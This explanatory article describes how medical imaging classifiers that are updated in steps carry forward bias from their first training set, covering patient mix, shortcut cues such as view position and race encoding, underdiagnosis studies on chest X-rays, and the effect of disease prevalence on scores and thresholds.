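# How Incremental Medical Imaging Models Inherit Demographic, Prevalence and Image-Quality Bias from Their First Training Data

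## What an incremental imaging model is and what it can inherit

A medical imaging model is a computer program that takes an X-ray, a CT scan, a retinal photograph or a slide of stained tissue and estimates whether the patient has a given disease. Developers train it on thousands of images with known diagnoses, using an algorithm that adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its estimates fit the diagnoses. The model may need updating later because patients, scanners and disease definitions change. Developers update an incremental model in steps, each starting from the previous version, instead of retraining it from scratch on all the data.

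The initial training set is the data developers used to train the first version of the model for its diagnostic task. It may contain few women over seventy, or come from a referral clinic where most patients are ill, or from a single make of scanner. Inherited bias is the lasting disparity that results when errors from such a skew persist through updates and affect some groups of patients more than others.

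Incremental updating is still more common in research than in clinics. *Continual Learning for Histopathology Image Classification in Class-Incremental Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Ralescu, 2026) describes the usual clinical practice as "train once, deploy forever", and most marketed devices stay locked between authorised updates. Most measurements of how updating affects imaging models therefore come from controlled experiments on public image collections.

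### From a scan to a decision

An image classifier is usually a neural network, a stack of layers in which each layer does simple arithmetic on the output of the one before. The last layer produces one number z for each disease, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts z into a score between 0 and 1. Few teams train a network from scratch. For example, *Neuron Incidence Redistribution for Fairness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) started with a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, replaced its last layer with a single sigmoid output, and then trained the whole network on medical images.

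To turn a score such as 0.37 into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold, and the software flags every patient who scores above it. *Neuron Incidence Redistribution* chose the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity on a validation set (images kept out of training for this purpose) and kept it fixed. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* chose the threshold with the best F1 score, which balances the share of sick patients found against the share of flags that are correct, and repeated the choice for each dataset. Either way, the threshold depends on the patients used to choose it, so at another hospital it can flag too many people or too few.

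### Measuring performance in two patient groups

Take an invented model that screens 1,200 patients from two groups. One patient in ten has the disease in both.

| | With the disease | Of these, flagged | Without the disease | Of these, flagged | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 90 | 900 | 90 | 90% | 10% |
| Group B | 20 | 14 | 180 | 9 | 70% | 5% |
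| Both | 120 | 104 | 1,080 | 99 | 87% | 9% |

The true-positive rate, or sensitivity, is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. The false-positive rate is the share of patients without the disease whom it flags. A subgroup gap is the difference in one of these rates between two groups, here 20 percentage points in the true-positive rate and 5 in the false-positive rate. A gap in the true-positive rate points to under-diagnosis of one group, and a gap in the false-positive rate to over-diagnosis. The rates in the bottom row look reasonable because five in six patients are in group A, even though the model misses nearly a third of the sick patients in group B.

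The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. Two groups can have equal AUCs and still show the disparity in the table. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the points for groups A and B can lie on the same curve. The model would then rank patients equally well within each group but give consistently lower scores to group B, so a shared threshold would miss more of group B's patients with the disease.

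Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed disease frequencies, would reveal this. In a well-calibrated model, about one in five patients who score about 0.2 have the disease. Suppose the average score is 0.10 in group A and 0.06 in group B. Since a tenth of each group is ill, the scores are right on average for A and too low for B. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) warns that poor calibration leads to systematic over- or undertreatment, and notes that studies report calibration less often than ranking ability.

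### Ways of updating a model

In full retraining, developers pool the old and new data and train a new network on all of it. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that industry tends to do this periodically despite the computing cost. The resulting network is not an incremental model, but researchers measure incremental models against it, usually under the name joint training.

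Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on new data, and can change all of its weights or only a few. Gupta, Stanley and De Sousa Ribeiro (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, left a large pretrained chest X-ray network unchanged and trained only small modules on its output. Recalibration is an even lighter update that corrects only the model's scores. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, list recalibration, revision and retraining as the standard options for updating clinical prediction models in general.

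Updates also differ in what is new about the data. A class-incremental update adds diseases. In *Fairness Evolution in Continual Learning for Medical Imaging*, Ceccon, Fabris and colleagues (2024) trained a chest X-ray model in five steps, each with two or three new findings, up to twelve in all. A domain-incremental update keeps the task and changes the source of the images, such as a new hospital or scanner. In the survey *Continual learning in medical image analysis* by Kumari, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), 44.4% of the medical studies were domain-incremental and 32.1% class-incremental.

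Real updates rarely fit a single category of incremental learning. In *Continual Learning for Domain Adaptation in Chest X-ray Classification*, Lenga, Schulz and Saalbach (2020) adapted a model from the US National Institutes of Health's ChestX-ray14 images to MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. This changed both the domain and the labels, since each collection had fourteen labels and they shared only seven.

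### Missing images and catastrophic forgetting

Full retraining needs the old images, and often nobody updating the model has them. Privacy rules restrict the long-term storage of patient data. *CARL-CXR* (Kavitha, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) also lists hospital governance and the volume of the files as obstacles. Lenga and colleagues point to models already used in a clinic that need adjusting to images acquired there, when the original data may be unavailable. Researchers now build this constraint into their experiments. In *PICE* (2026), a method for adding diseases to an image classifier, each update can use only the current dataset.

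Further training on the new images alone tends to make the network lose what it could do before, quickly and drastically. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated it in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990. It happens because training moves the weights wherever they reduce errors on the current data, and nothing holds them at the values that the earlier data required. Van de Ven and colleagues explain that the network does not lack capacity, since it can learn both tasks when their examples are mixed together.

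How much a model forgets depends heavily on the kind of update. In the experiment by Lenga and colleagues, fine-tuning on the Boston images raised the mean AUC on those images from 0.783 to 0.825 but lowered it on the original images from 0.811 to 0.771. Performance on some findings fell much more steeply than the mean. For hernia, which the Boston labels did not include, the fine-tuned model had an AUC of only 0.61 on the original images, compared with 0.92 after joint training on both collections.

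Adding diseases does more damage, because the new data have no labels for the old diseases. In the five-step experiment by Ceccon and colleagues, plain fine-tuning ended with a mean AUC of 0.55, little better than guessing, while joint training reached 0.78. *EndoCIL* (2025) reports a similar collapse on Hyper-Kvasir, a public set of endoscopy images, with a final accuracy of 35.4% for fine-tuning and 88.1% for joint training.

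Methods that reduce forgetting trade off stability (how strongly the update keeps old knowledge) against plasticity (how readily the model takes up new knowledge). The August 2026 study *What to Preserve, Where to Adapt* measured this trade-off in models that outline organs and lesions in gynaecological scans. Models kept most of their earlier performance but learned little of the new task when only the layers near the middle of the network could change. Letting more of the network change improved learning of the new task but caused the models to forget far more of the old one.

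A model that forgets some of what it learned at its first hospital can still keep that hospital's biases. A fall in AUC on the old patients shows that the model has lost some useful ability, but not which associations it has lost. For example, it can lose the ability to recognise a hernia while still giving low scores to group B.

### What can be skewed, and what carries the skew forward

An initial training set can be skewed in its patient mix (age, sex, race or severity of illness), its disease prevalence (the share of patients who have the disease) and its image quality (scanner, settings, resolution, noise). Prevalence in research data can be far from that in a screening clinic. The review *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* cites a cohort of 1,518 patients, 72.3% of whom had lung cancer.

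The skews tend to occur together because a dataset usually comes from a particular institution with its own patients and machines. Kavitha and colleagues note that MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, two of the most widely used chest X-ray collections, share a list of fourteen findings but differ in demographics, scanner manufacturer, imaging protocol and labelling method. Such combinations can lead a model to learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data without being signs of the disease. For example, if a hospital images its sickest patients with a portable machine, the look of a portable image becomes a shortcut.

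The weights are the most obvious way for a skew to pass from one version to the next. Fine-tuning starts from the earlier version's weights, and some designs leave most of them unchanged. The threshold can also carry a skew by itself if developers replace the weights but keep a cut-off chosen on the first hospital's patients.

A model can also inherit bias through stored images. Some update methods mix a stored sample of old images into the new training data, and a sample from a skewed collection will normally be skewed too. When images can't be stored, a method can use a statistical summary instead, as in *PICE*, but the summary still describes the same patients.

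Labels made with the model's help are easier to overlook. Pseudo-labelling, one of the methods Ceccon and colleagues tested, runs the old model on the new images, applies a threshold to its scores, and uses the results as labels for the old diseases. If the old model misses a disease in group B, the new images of those patients enter training labelled as not having it, and the next version learns the error. Something similar can happen when clinicians who have seen the model's output write the diagnoses.

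Full retraining blocks only some of these routes. It discards the old weights, but the training pool normally still contains the old images and any labels that an earlier version helped to produce.

### Defining inherited bias

Inherited bias is a disparity in an updated model that would be absent or smaller if the initial training set had been different and the updates the same. The definition is counterfactual: it compares the model in use with one that nobody may ever have trained. Write G(I, U) for the size of the subgroup gap, on a fixed set of test patients, in a model first trained on data I and then put through updates U. With I′ as an alternative initial training set, the inherited part of the gap is

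G(I, U) − G(I′, U).

Suppose the model in the table, with its 20-point gap in the true-positive rate, has been through two updates. Its developers train a new first version on a balanced set, apply the same two updates, and find a gap of 8 points. Then 12 of the original 20 points are inherited, and the other 8 come from something else. The inherited amount always depends on the chosen alternative, I′.

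Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, made this kind of comparison using everyday photographs. They trained one classifier of cats and dogs on pictures in which the dogs, but not the cats, always appeared with people, and another on pictures with no people at all. After fine-tuning on pictures without people, the first classifier was still highly sensitive to the presence of a person. They call this spread of a learned bias from one training stage to another bias transfer. It also depends on the updates. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, likewise found that fine-tuned models can inherit a bias, but that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct it.

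A disparity can persist through every version of a model without being inherited. If each new hospital also sends few patients from group B, or images them badly, the model relearns the disparity with every update. Replacing the initial training set would then narrow the gap only slightly, perhaps from 20 points to 18, and the remedy would be to improve the new data. Seeing the gap in version after version therefore doesn't show whether it was inherited.

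An update can also introduce a disparity. Ceccon and colleagues tested Learning without Forgetting, a method that penalises the new version for departing from the old version's outputs. On CheXpert, its final true-positive rate was 2.8 percentage points higher for men than for women, compared with 0.8 points for joint training on the same findings, so the stepwise procedure seems to have added the other 2 points. This effect is small, and the experiment does not measure inheritance because it never varied the initial training set. The gap between the youngest and oldest patients was smaller under Learning without Forgetting than under joint training (5.9 points against 14.8), but mean AUC was also much lower (0.68 against 0.78). Plain fine-tuning had a sex gap of only 0.2 points, but it had almost no diagnostic ability.

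A new disparity can also appear without a model update. Davis and colleagues use the term fairness drift for performance that deteriorates faster in one group than in another as patients and clinical practice change.

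## How patient mix and image quality in a dataset become diagnostic errors

An update can pass on a disparity only if an earlier version learned it, and a single training run can create one. This can happen when the initial training set has too few patients from a group, contains a shortcut that links the group to the diagnosis, or has images of the group that are systematically different or worse. Researchers have studied these problems mainly in public collections of chest X-rays, which are large and record each patient's sex, age and sometimes race. The evidence comes from controlled experiments and retrospective analyses of stored images.

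### From skew to error in one training run

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error over all images. If five in six images come from group A and one in six from group B, that average is

L = (5/6) × L_A + (1/6) × L_B,

where L_A and L_B are the average errors within each group. Suppose a change in the weights would lower L_A by 1 unit but raise L_B by 4. The overall average would still fall, by 1/6 of a unit, so training favours the change. This only harms group B if the two groups need different weights. If the disease looks the same in both, the images from group A teach the model most of what it needs for group B, and a shortage of B matters little.

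A shortcut works differently, by making the score depend on a cue other than the evidence of disease. Suppose the last layer's output, z, is the evidence of disease plus b times a cue that is 1 in images from group B and 0 in images from group A. If patients from group B had the diagnosis less often in the training data, a negative b reduces the training error. With b = −0.5, an image that would otherwise score 0.50 scores 0.38 if it comes from group B. Because z falls by the same amount for every patient in the group, healthy or ill, the group's AUC stays the same while its true-positive and false-positive rates both fall. Adding more images with the same association would not help. Differences in disease rates, treatment or equipment can create such an association.

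Doctors insert chest drains to treat a collapsed lung, so the drain and the diagnosis tend to appear in the same images. *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review of 63 studies, cites work by Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues indicating that models may learn to use the drain as a shortcut for the diagnosis. Such a model would do worst on untreated patients.

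Poor image quality causes errors in a third way, by hiding signs of disease. When a group's images are noisy or blurred, the scores of its sick and healthy patients overlap more. This lowers the group's AUC, and changing the threshold cannot fix it. Images that differ without hiding disease, such as darker ones, may instead raise or lower all of the group's scores and produce the same error rates as a shortcut. The pattern of errors therefore narrows down the possible causes but does not identify which one is responsible.

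### Too few examples of a group

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues isolated the effect of a shortage of images from one sex. They trained networks on ChestX-ray14 with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the images from women. The male and female sets had equal numbers of cases of each disease, so the networks could not use unequal disease rates as a shortcut. They repeated the experiment with 20 random selections of images and tested every model on men and women separately.

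Models trained on only one sex were consistently worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones in the other sex, as measured by AUC. This held whether the training images came from male or female patients. When a quarter of the images came from the minority sex, the average AUC for that sex was still significantly lower than with a balanced set. The balanced models did about as well on each sex as models trained on that sex alone, so including both did not measurably reduce performance. The same tendency appeared in CheXpert and with two other network designs.

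The result does not hold for every kind of image. Xu and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Petersen and colleagues on brain scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, in which performance was not significantly worse for the under-represented sex. Larrazabal and colleagues attribute their own result to structural differences between male and female chest images. Xu and colleagues report that Weng and colleagues tested whether breast tissue, which lies over the lungs in an X-ray, explained the sex gap, and that the results did not support this explanation. It still seems to be unknown why chest X-rays are so sensitive to the balance of the sexes.

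Whole regions can also be missing from a dataset. The 2023 review *AI pitfalls and what not to do* cites an analysis of papers from 2015 to 2019. The US data for imaging models in those papers came largely from California, Massachusetts and New York, and 34 states contributed none.

### Which patients the models underdiagnose

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used public image collections as they were, whereas Larrazabal and colleagues had created their imbalance on purpose. In this retrospective study, they trained a network on each of MIMIC-CXR (371,858 images), CheXpert (223,648) and ChestX-ray14 (112,120), and on all three combined. They focused on the label "no finding", which means that an image shows none of the listed diseases. They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share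 of patients with at least one finding whom the model labels "no finding". They used the same threshold for all groups.

On MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in more than one of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. The groups with the most underdiagnosis also tended to have the least overdiagnosis (healthy patients flagged as ill). Random noise would have increased both kinds of error, so this pattern suggests that the model's scores for whole groups had shifted towards "healthy".

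A shortage of images cannot fully explain why models underdiagnose one sex more than the other. Women were the more underdiagnosed sex in MIMIC-CXR, although they supplied 48% of its images. In ChestX-ray14, men supplied 56% of the images and were still underdiagnosed more often than women. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues caution that ChestX-ray14 comes from a research hospital that admits only patients with illnesses under study, and that some of its subgroups are small.

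The labels are another possible cause. Software extracted them from radiologists' reports, and nobody had checked whether it worked equally well for all groups. The reports may also reflect underdiagnosis by clinicians. A model trained on such labels would repeat the missed diagnoses, and a test with labels from the same source would count them as correct. The true gaps could then be larger than the measured ones.

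Models trained without disease labels can also underdiagnose some groups more than others. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested one such model, CheXzero, in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. A foundation model is a large pretrained network that developers can use for many tasks. A vision-language model learns from images paired with text, here X-rays and their reports, so a user can ask it about a disease in words. On 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero reached an AUC of 0.92 to 0.94 for three findings, matching or exceeding three board-certified radiologists, but its underdiagnosis gaps between groups were larger than the radiologists' for all three.

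Yang and colleagues also tested CheXzero on PadChest, a Spanish collection. The model's underdiagnosis rates for men and women differed by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. The rates for patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 differed by more than 20 points for 45 of the 48. Some of these estimates depend on few patients. For example, the largest sex gap, 24 points for multiple lung nodules, came from 102 images. Still, the results give little reason to think that learning from reports instead of labels removes the problem, since reports can contain the same omissions.

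*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) found similar disparities in an earlier foundation model for chest X-rays, using a retrospective analysis of 127,118 CheXpert images from 42,884 patients. The review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* gives figures from this line of work, with performance measured as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Compared with the average across subgroups, performance was 6.8 to 7.8% lower for women on "no finding" and 10.7 to 11.6% lower for Black patients on pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

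### Poor ranking or a poorly placed threshold

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (August 2026) examined whether such gaps come from how models rank patients or from the threshold. They took nine public pretrained networks, left the weights unchanged, and trained a simple classifier on each network's output for each of 13 chest findings, which gave 117 models. Each model used one threshold for all patients, chosen to find 80% of the cases in a validation set. They also repeatedly resampled the patients to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce.

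| Test patients | Models with a significant race difference in AUC | Models with a significant race difference in false-positive rate | Median difference in false-positive rate | Median difference expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals together | 40 of 117 | 117 of 117 | 21.0 points | 3.0 points |
| MIMIC-CXR only | 0 of 117 | 107 of 117 | 11.8 points | 3.8 points |
| CheXpert only | 0 of 117 | 54 of 117 | 5.9 points | 2.9 points |

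Each difference is between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates. Pooling the hospitals inflated these differences because racial groups were unevenly spread between hospitals, so part of the apparent difference between races was a difference between hospitals. All 552 Hispanic test patients came from the Boston collection, while 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients came from Stanford's CheXpert.

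Within each hospital, the models appeared to rank patients of different races about equally well, but the test was not very sensitive. In the Boston data, an AUC difference typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant, even before correction for multiple tests. False-positive rates differed much more clearly. The groups with the lowest false-positive rates also tended to have the lowest true-positive rates, which is the pattern a shift in scores produces, although no difference in true-positive rate was significant by itself.

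The results for age differed from those for race. Within hospitals, AUC differed significantly between age groups in 64 of the 117 models, so many models ranked patients more accurately in some age groups than in others. A new threshold would only partly correct this.

Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant sex difference in AUC in four of the five collections that recorded sex. This is compatible with the results of Larrazabal and colleagues, because Lotfinia and colleagues trained their classifiers on pooled data with plenty of men and women, so there was no shortage of one sex as in the earlier experiment.

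### Race is recognisable in medical images

A model can use a patient's group as a shortcut only if the image contains some trace of it. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. The networks kept their accuracy on images from other hospitals. Radiologists had generally assumed that X-rays did not reveal a patient's race.

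The researchers then tried to find the cue by elimination. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and disease labels alone reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65, still far below the image models. Removing bone-density information made little difference. One ninth of the image was usually enough to predict race, and the models did better than chance even on images reduced to 4 × 4 pixels. The cue seems to be spread throughout the image, so developers cannot simply crop it out.

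Models trained for other purposes also pick up demographic information. Yang and colleagues left CheXzero's weights unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its internal features, the numbers the network computes before its final output. The classifier predicted sex with an AUC of 0.92, whether a patient was aged 18 to 40 with 0.94, and whether a patient was Black with 0.78. Radiologists did only slightly better than guessing on race. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that disease models for retinal and skin images also encode demographic attributes. Sometimes a patient's demographic group is about as easy to recognise as the disease. In *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (2025), classifiers using photoacoustic images of the calf, made with laser light and ultrasound, had an AUC of 0.75 for sex and 0.79 for artery disease,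 though both estimates were very uncertain.

### How images differ between patient groups

Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite work by Burns and colleagues showing that a network can identify race using only an image's greyscale histogram, a count of how many pixels have each brightness. Because a histogram contains no outlines of organs, part of the cue to race may come from exposure and processing, although body build also affects brightness.

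View position is a likely contributor. For a posteroanterior chest X-ray, the patient usually stands facing the detector and the beam enters from behind. Patients too ill to stand get an anteroposterior X-ray, often from a portable machine at the bedside. The beam enters from the front, which makes the heart look larger. A model can use the look of a bedside image as a shortcut and give it a higher disease score. If one racial group has a larger share of standing images, its scores will tend to be lower, and a threshold shared across groups will miss more of its disease cases.

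William Lotter examined acquisition parameters in a 2024 article in *Nature Communications*. According to Sutariya and Petersen, technical parameters such as view position were major contributors to the recognition of race. Lotfinia and colleagues report that Lotter reduced an underdiagnosis gap between racial groups by choosing a separate threshold for each view.

View position does not fully explain the racial differences in false-positive rates. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared racial groups within the same hospital and view, the rate still differed significantly in 102 of 117 models, and in 88 when they also held age constant. Gichoya and colleagues found that their models could still recognise race when trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment, and concluded that the models did not depend on local imaging habits. Both findings can be right if several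 cues carry the same information, because a model can use the remaining cues when one is removed.

In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cues using a system that describes in words how two sets of images differ. They trained a network to classify race and selected the X-rays it most confidently classified as coming from White or Asian patients. The White set showed more medical devices, such as implanted ports for giving drugs, and the Asian set showed more normal findings, such as well-expanded lungs. The researchers conclude that race recognition depends more on how images are acquired and patients are treated than on anatomy. The evidence is only suggestive, because selecting the most confident cases exaggerates the differences between the groups, and the two sets may have differed in actual illness. The study also did not measure errors in a model that diagnoses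 disease.

Equipment also varies between hospitals. *Detection and prioritization of COVID-19 infected patients from CXR images* (2024) found that participating hospitals differed significantly in their use of computed radiography, in which a separate reader scans an imaging plate, and digital radiography, in which the detector produces the image directly. If the hospitals with older equipment serve poorer or more rural patients, detector type becomes a proxy for patient group. *Drop the shortcuts* (Wang, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem with tissue slides, in which a breast cancer algorithm picked up ethnicity from the staining patterns of one site that had more Black patients than the others.

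Exposure and compression can also affect groups unequally. X-rays of larger patients need more radiation to reach the same quality, so a fixed setting gives noisier images. Compression and resizing discard fine detail, and a small clinic with a slow connection may compress its images more than a large hospital. Losing this detail matters most for diseases with small signs. The loss does little to hide the patient's group, since in experiments by Gichoya and colleagues the AUC for predicting race stayed above 0.95 at resolutions of 160 × 160 pixels and higher.

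### Ungradable retinal photographs and the colour of skin

Retinal screening programmes reject photographs as ungradable when they are too dark or blurred to read. Cataracts and small pupils are common causes, and both are more frequent in old age. If developers leave the rejected photographs out of the initial training set, the set underrepresents older patients, especially those with cataracts.

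Rejecting photographs can also hide a gap between subgroups from the people evaluating the model. In an invented example, a programme rejects 5% of photographs from people under 60 and 20% from people over 75, whether or not they have the disease, and the model finds 90% of the disease in each group's remaining photographs. There is no gap between the groups on the accepted photographs, but when all patients are counted, the model finds 85.5% of the disease in the younger group and 72% in the older one. The harm then depends on what happens to the patients whose photographs were rejected, whom many programmes refer to a specialist.

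A model can also learn image quality as a feature. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, split the internal output of RETFound, a foundation model for retinal photographs, into separate features and asked an ophthalmologist to review 19 of them. The ophthalmologist rejected six, four of which responded to image borders or other artefacts of image quality. One of the rejected features predicted cataract well by responding to haze. Cataract clouds the lens, so haze is a plausible sign of it, but in a glaucoma model the same feature might mainly identify older eyes.

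In skin imaging, a poor photograph can distort the skin-tone estimate used to group patients. Researchers often estimate skin tone with the individual typology angle, calculated from the lightness and yellowness of skin pixels. Underexposure makes skin look darker, so the estimate depends on lighting as well as on the patient. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Kalb and colleagues in which the size of the disparity changed with the method of calculating the angle. This suggests that the measured disparity depends on how researchers assign patients to groups, a more cautious reading than that of Xu and colleagues, who take the result as proof that the unfairness comes from the labelling procedure.

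Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant difference in performance by skin type in any of eight models that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant. Their test set had only 689 images of the two darkest skin types, against 2,394 of the two lightest, so they would probably have missed an AUC difference smaller than about 0.07.

### From recognising a group to using it

Sutariya and Petersen point out that a model can recognise a patient's race or age without necessarily using it to diagnose. They trained a network to detect chest diseases and then tried to predict race from its features, and the AUC was only 0.64. The networks that Gichoya and colleagues trained specifically to recognise race did far better. An image can therefore contain much more information about race than a disease model keeps.

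In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) compared the features of disease models with those of a network trained only on everyday photographs. According to Sutariya and Petersen's summary, both sets of features predicted race about equally well, so training on disease had not made the network noticeably better at recognising race. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test patients to balance race, age and disease rates, some of the differences in error rates shrank, which means that those differences had come partly from the mix of patients in the test set.

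Other evidence suggests that models do use demographic information. Wang, Kuo and colleagues found that distorting the training images made demographics harder to recognise and narrowed several disparities. But distortion changes much else that a network learns, so the disparities may not have narrowed because demographics were harder to recognise.

Sharma's study comes closer to testing whether a disease classifier uses age and sex. A network represents each image as a list of numbers, and a property such as age corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of these lists. Sharma removed the directions for age and sex, retrained a simple disease classifier on what remained, and measured the fall in AUC. Researchers usually interpret a fall as evidence of a shortcut, but it could also mean that the disease and ageing change the image in the same way, which Sharma calls overlap. For example,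 glaucoma and ageing both alter the optic disc, the point where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

To separate the two explanations, Sharma paired each patient who had the disease with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age differed by at most two years. Within these pairs, age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis, so a shortcut has nothing to offer. If removing the directions still lowers the AUC, the features must overlap. Removing any two directions costs something, so Sharma repeated the procedure with ages and sexes shuffled at random between patients and subtracted the average loss:

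excess cost = loss with the real age and sex directions − average loss with shuffled ones.

The test covered six foundation models in twelve combinations of model, dataset and disease. Before matching, removing age and sex lowered the AUC in all twelve. The largest losses, up to 0.09, were on PAPILA, a set of 420 retinal photographs whose healthy patients are younger than its glaucoma patients. After matching 79 pairs by age, which left too few to match on sex as well, the loss on PAPILA was no longer detectable, although the classifiers still recognised glaucoma with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.80. In the larger datasets, matching on age alone left a small loss in several combinations, and matching on sex as well removed it. Sharma concludes that the models used age and sex as shortcuts in every case.

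The amount of information a model's features contained about a group did not predict how much the model relied on it. The features of the chest X-ray models revealed sex almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.99, but removing both age and sex lowered diagnostic AUC by only 0.013 to 0.026. On PAPILA, the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose network, contained less information about age than RETFound's, but DINOv2's performance fell more when Sharma removed that information. On another retinal dataset, DINOv2's performance fell the least. Reliance depended on how closely age and sex correlated with the diagnosis in the classifier's training data. An auditor should therefore look for the origin of such a shortcut in the initial training set.

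Among healthy PAPILA eyes, the ten with the highest glaucoma scores belonged to people 15 years older on average than the ten with the lowest, although the two groups had similar optic cup-to-disc ratios, a key sign of glaucoma. If the same threshold were used for all ages, healthy older people would receive more false alarms. Fine-tuning RETFound on PAPILA nearly doubled the correlation between score and age in healthy eyes, from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50, while the overall AUC barely changed. On the larger dataset, where age and diagnosis were less closely linked, the correlation rose only from 0.11 to about 0.15.

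Sharma's method cannot reliably detect an overlap that lowers AUC by less than about 0.005, and it underestimates larger ones because a classifier can rebuild some of the erased information from related features. The matching did not account for hospital or scanner, and the study did not examine race. A model that recognises a group does not necessarily perform worse on it, and a disparity can also arise without any use of group identity, for instance when noisy images hide the disease.

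### Equal numbers do not guarantee equal errors

Under-representation does not seem to be the whole problem, because pretraining on equal numbers of images from each racial group did not remove differences in errors between groups. Lotfinia and colleagues pretrained networks on 5,576 chest X-rays from each of five racial categories and compared them with networks pretrained on the natural mix of 180,300 images. With both kinds of pretraining, racial groups within a hospital differed significantly in the false-positive rate but not in AUC. The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained classifiers on the output of a network with random weights, which had learned nothing from any image.

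The experiment does not rule out a benefit from balancing all the data. The final classifiers still learned from the ordinary, unbalanced mix, and their shared thresholds came from mixed validation data. The balanced set was also less than a sixth the size of the natural one. Groups with equal numbers of images can still differ in how ill the patients are, which view the hospital takes, or how accurate the labels are. Larrazabal and colleagues had equalised the number of cases of each disease as well as the number of images, which few developers working with ordinary hospital data can do without discarding much of it.

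## How the first dataset's disease rates persist in scores and thresholds

A model also learns from its initial training set how common the disease is, and that rate influences every score it produces. Research datasets usually have a higher proportion of disease cases than clinics do, because developers want enough cases for the model to learn from. The review *Reproducibility of artificial intelligence models in computed tomography of the head* compared the datasets of 30 articles with epidemiological figures. Mean prevalence was 50% in the training sets and 22% in the real world. The test sets averaged 47%, so testing on them would not have exposed the difference.

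### How prevalence enters a score

Let π be the prevalence in the training data. For a patient with image x, Bayes' rule gives

odds of disease given x = [P(x | disease) / P(x | no disease)] × π/(1 − π).

The ratio in square brackets, called the likelihood ratio, is how much more common such an image is among sick patients than among healthy ones. In a well-calibrated model, the last layer's output z is the logarithm of these odds. Writing logit(p) for ln(p/(1 − p)),

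z = ln(likelihood ratio) + logit(π).

Only the last term depends on prevalence. Moving the model to a clinic with prevalence π′ therefore means taking out the old term and putting in the new one:

new log-odds = old log-odds + logit(π′) − logit(π).

Suppose prevalence was 30% in the training data and is 5% at the clinic. The log-odds z of every score should then fall by about 2.1. A patient who scores 0.50 has z = 0, which becomes −2.1, a probability of about 11%.

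A flag is also less likely to be correct at the clinic. Suppose the model flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. Among 1,000 patients like those in the training set, it flags 270 sick and 70 healthy people, so its positive predictive value (the share of flags that are correct) is 79%. Among 1,000 patients at the clinic, it flags 45 sick and 95 healthy people, so its positive predictive value is 32%.

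The correction makes scores match patients' risk, but because it shifts all scores equally, it leaves the ranking of patients unchanged and does not reduce the number of false alarms at a given sensitivity. That number can be large, as a 2025 competition showed. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of eleven teams that built models to detect early cancerous changes in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet linked to acid reflux. About 12% of the test images showed such changes. At the threshold that found 90% of them, the best model's positive predictive value, the share of flagged images that were truly positive, was 32%. When the organisers resampled the images to one positive per 100 negatives, the ratio they expect in routine surveillance, the value fell to 3.5%. The lower prevalence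 explains nearly all of this fall, since a false-positive rate of about 27% in both cases would produce roughly these values.

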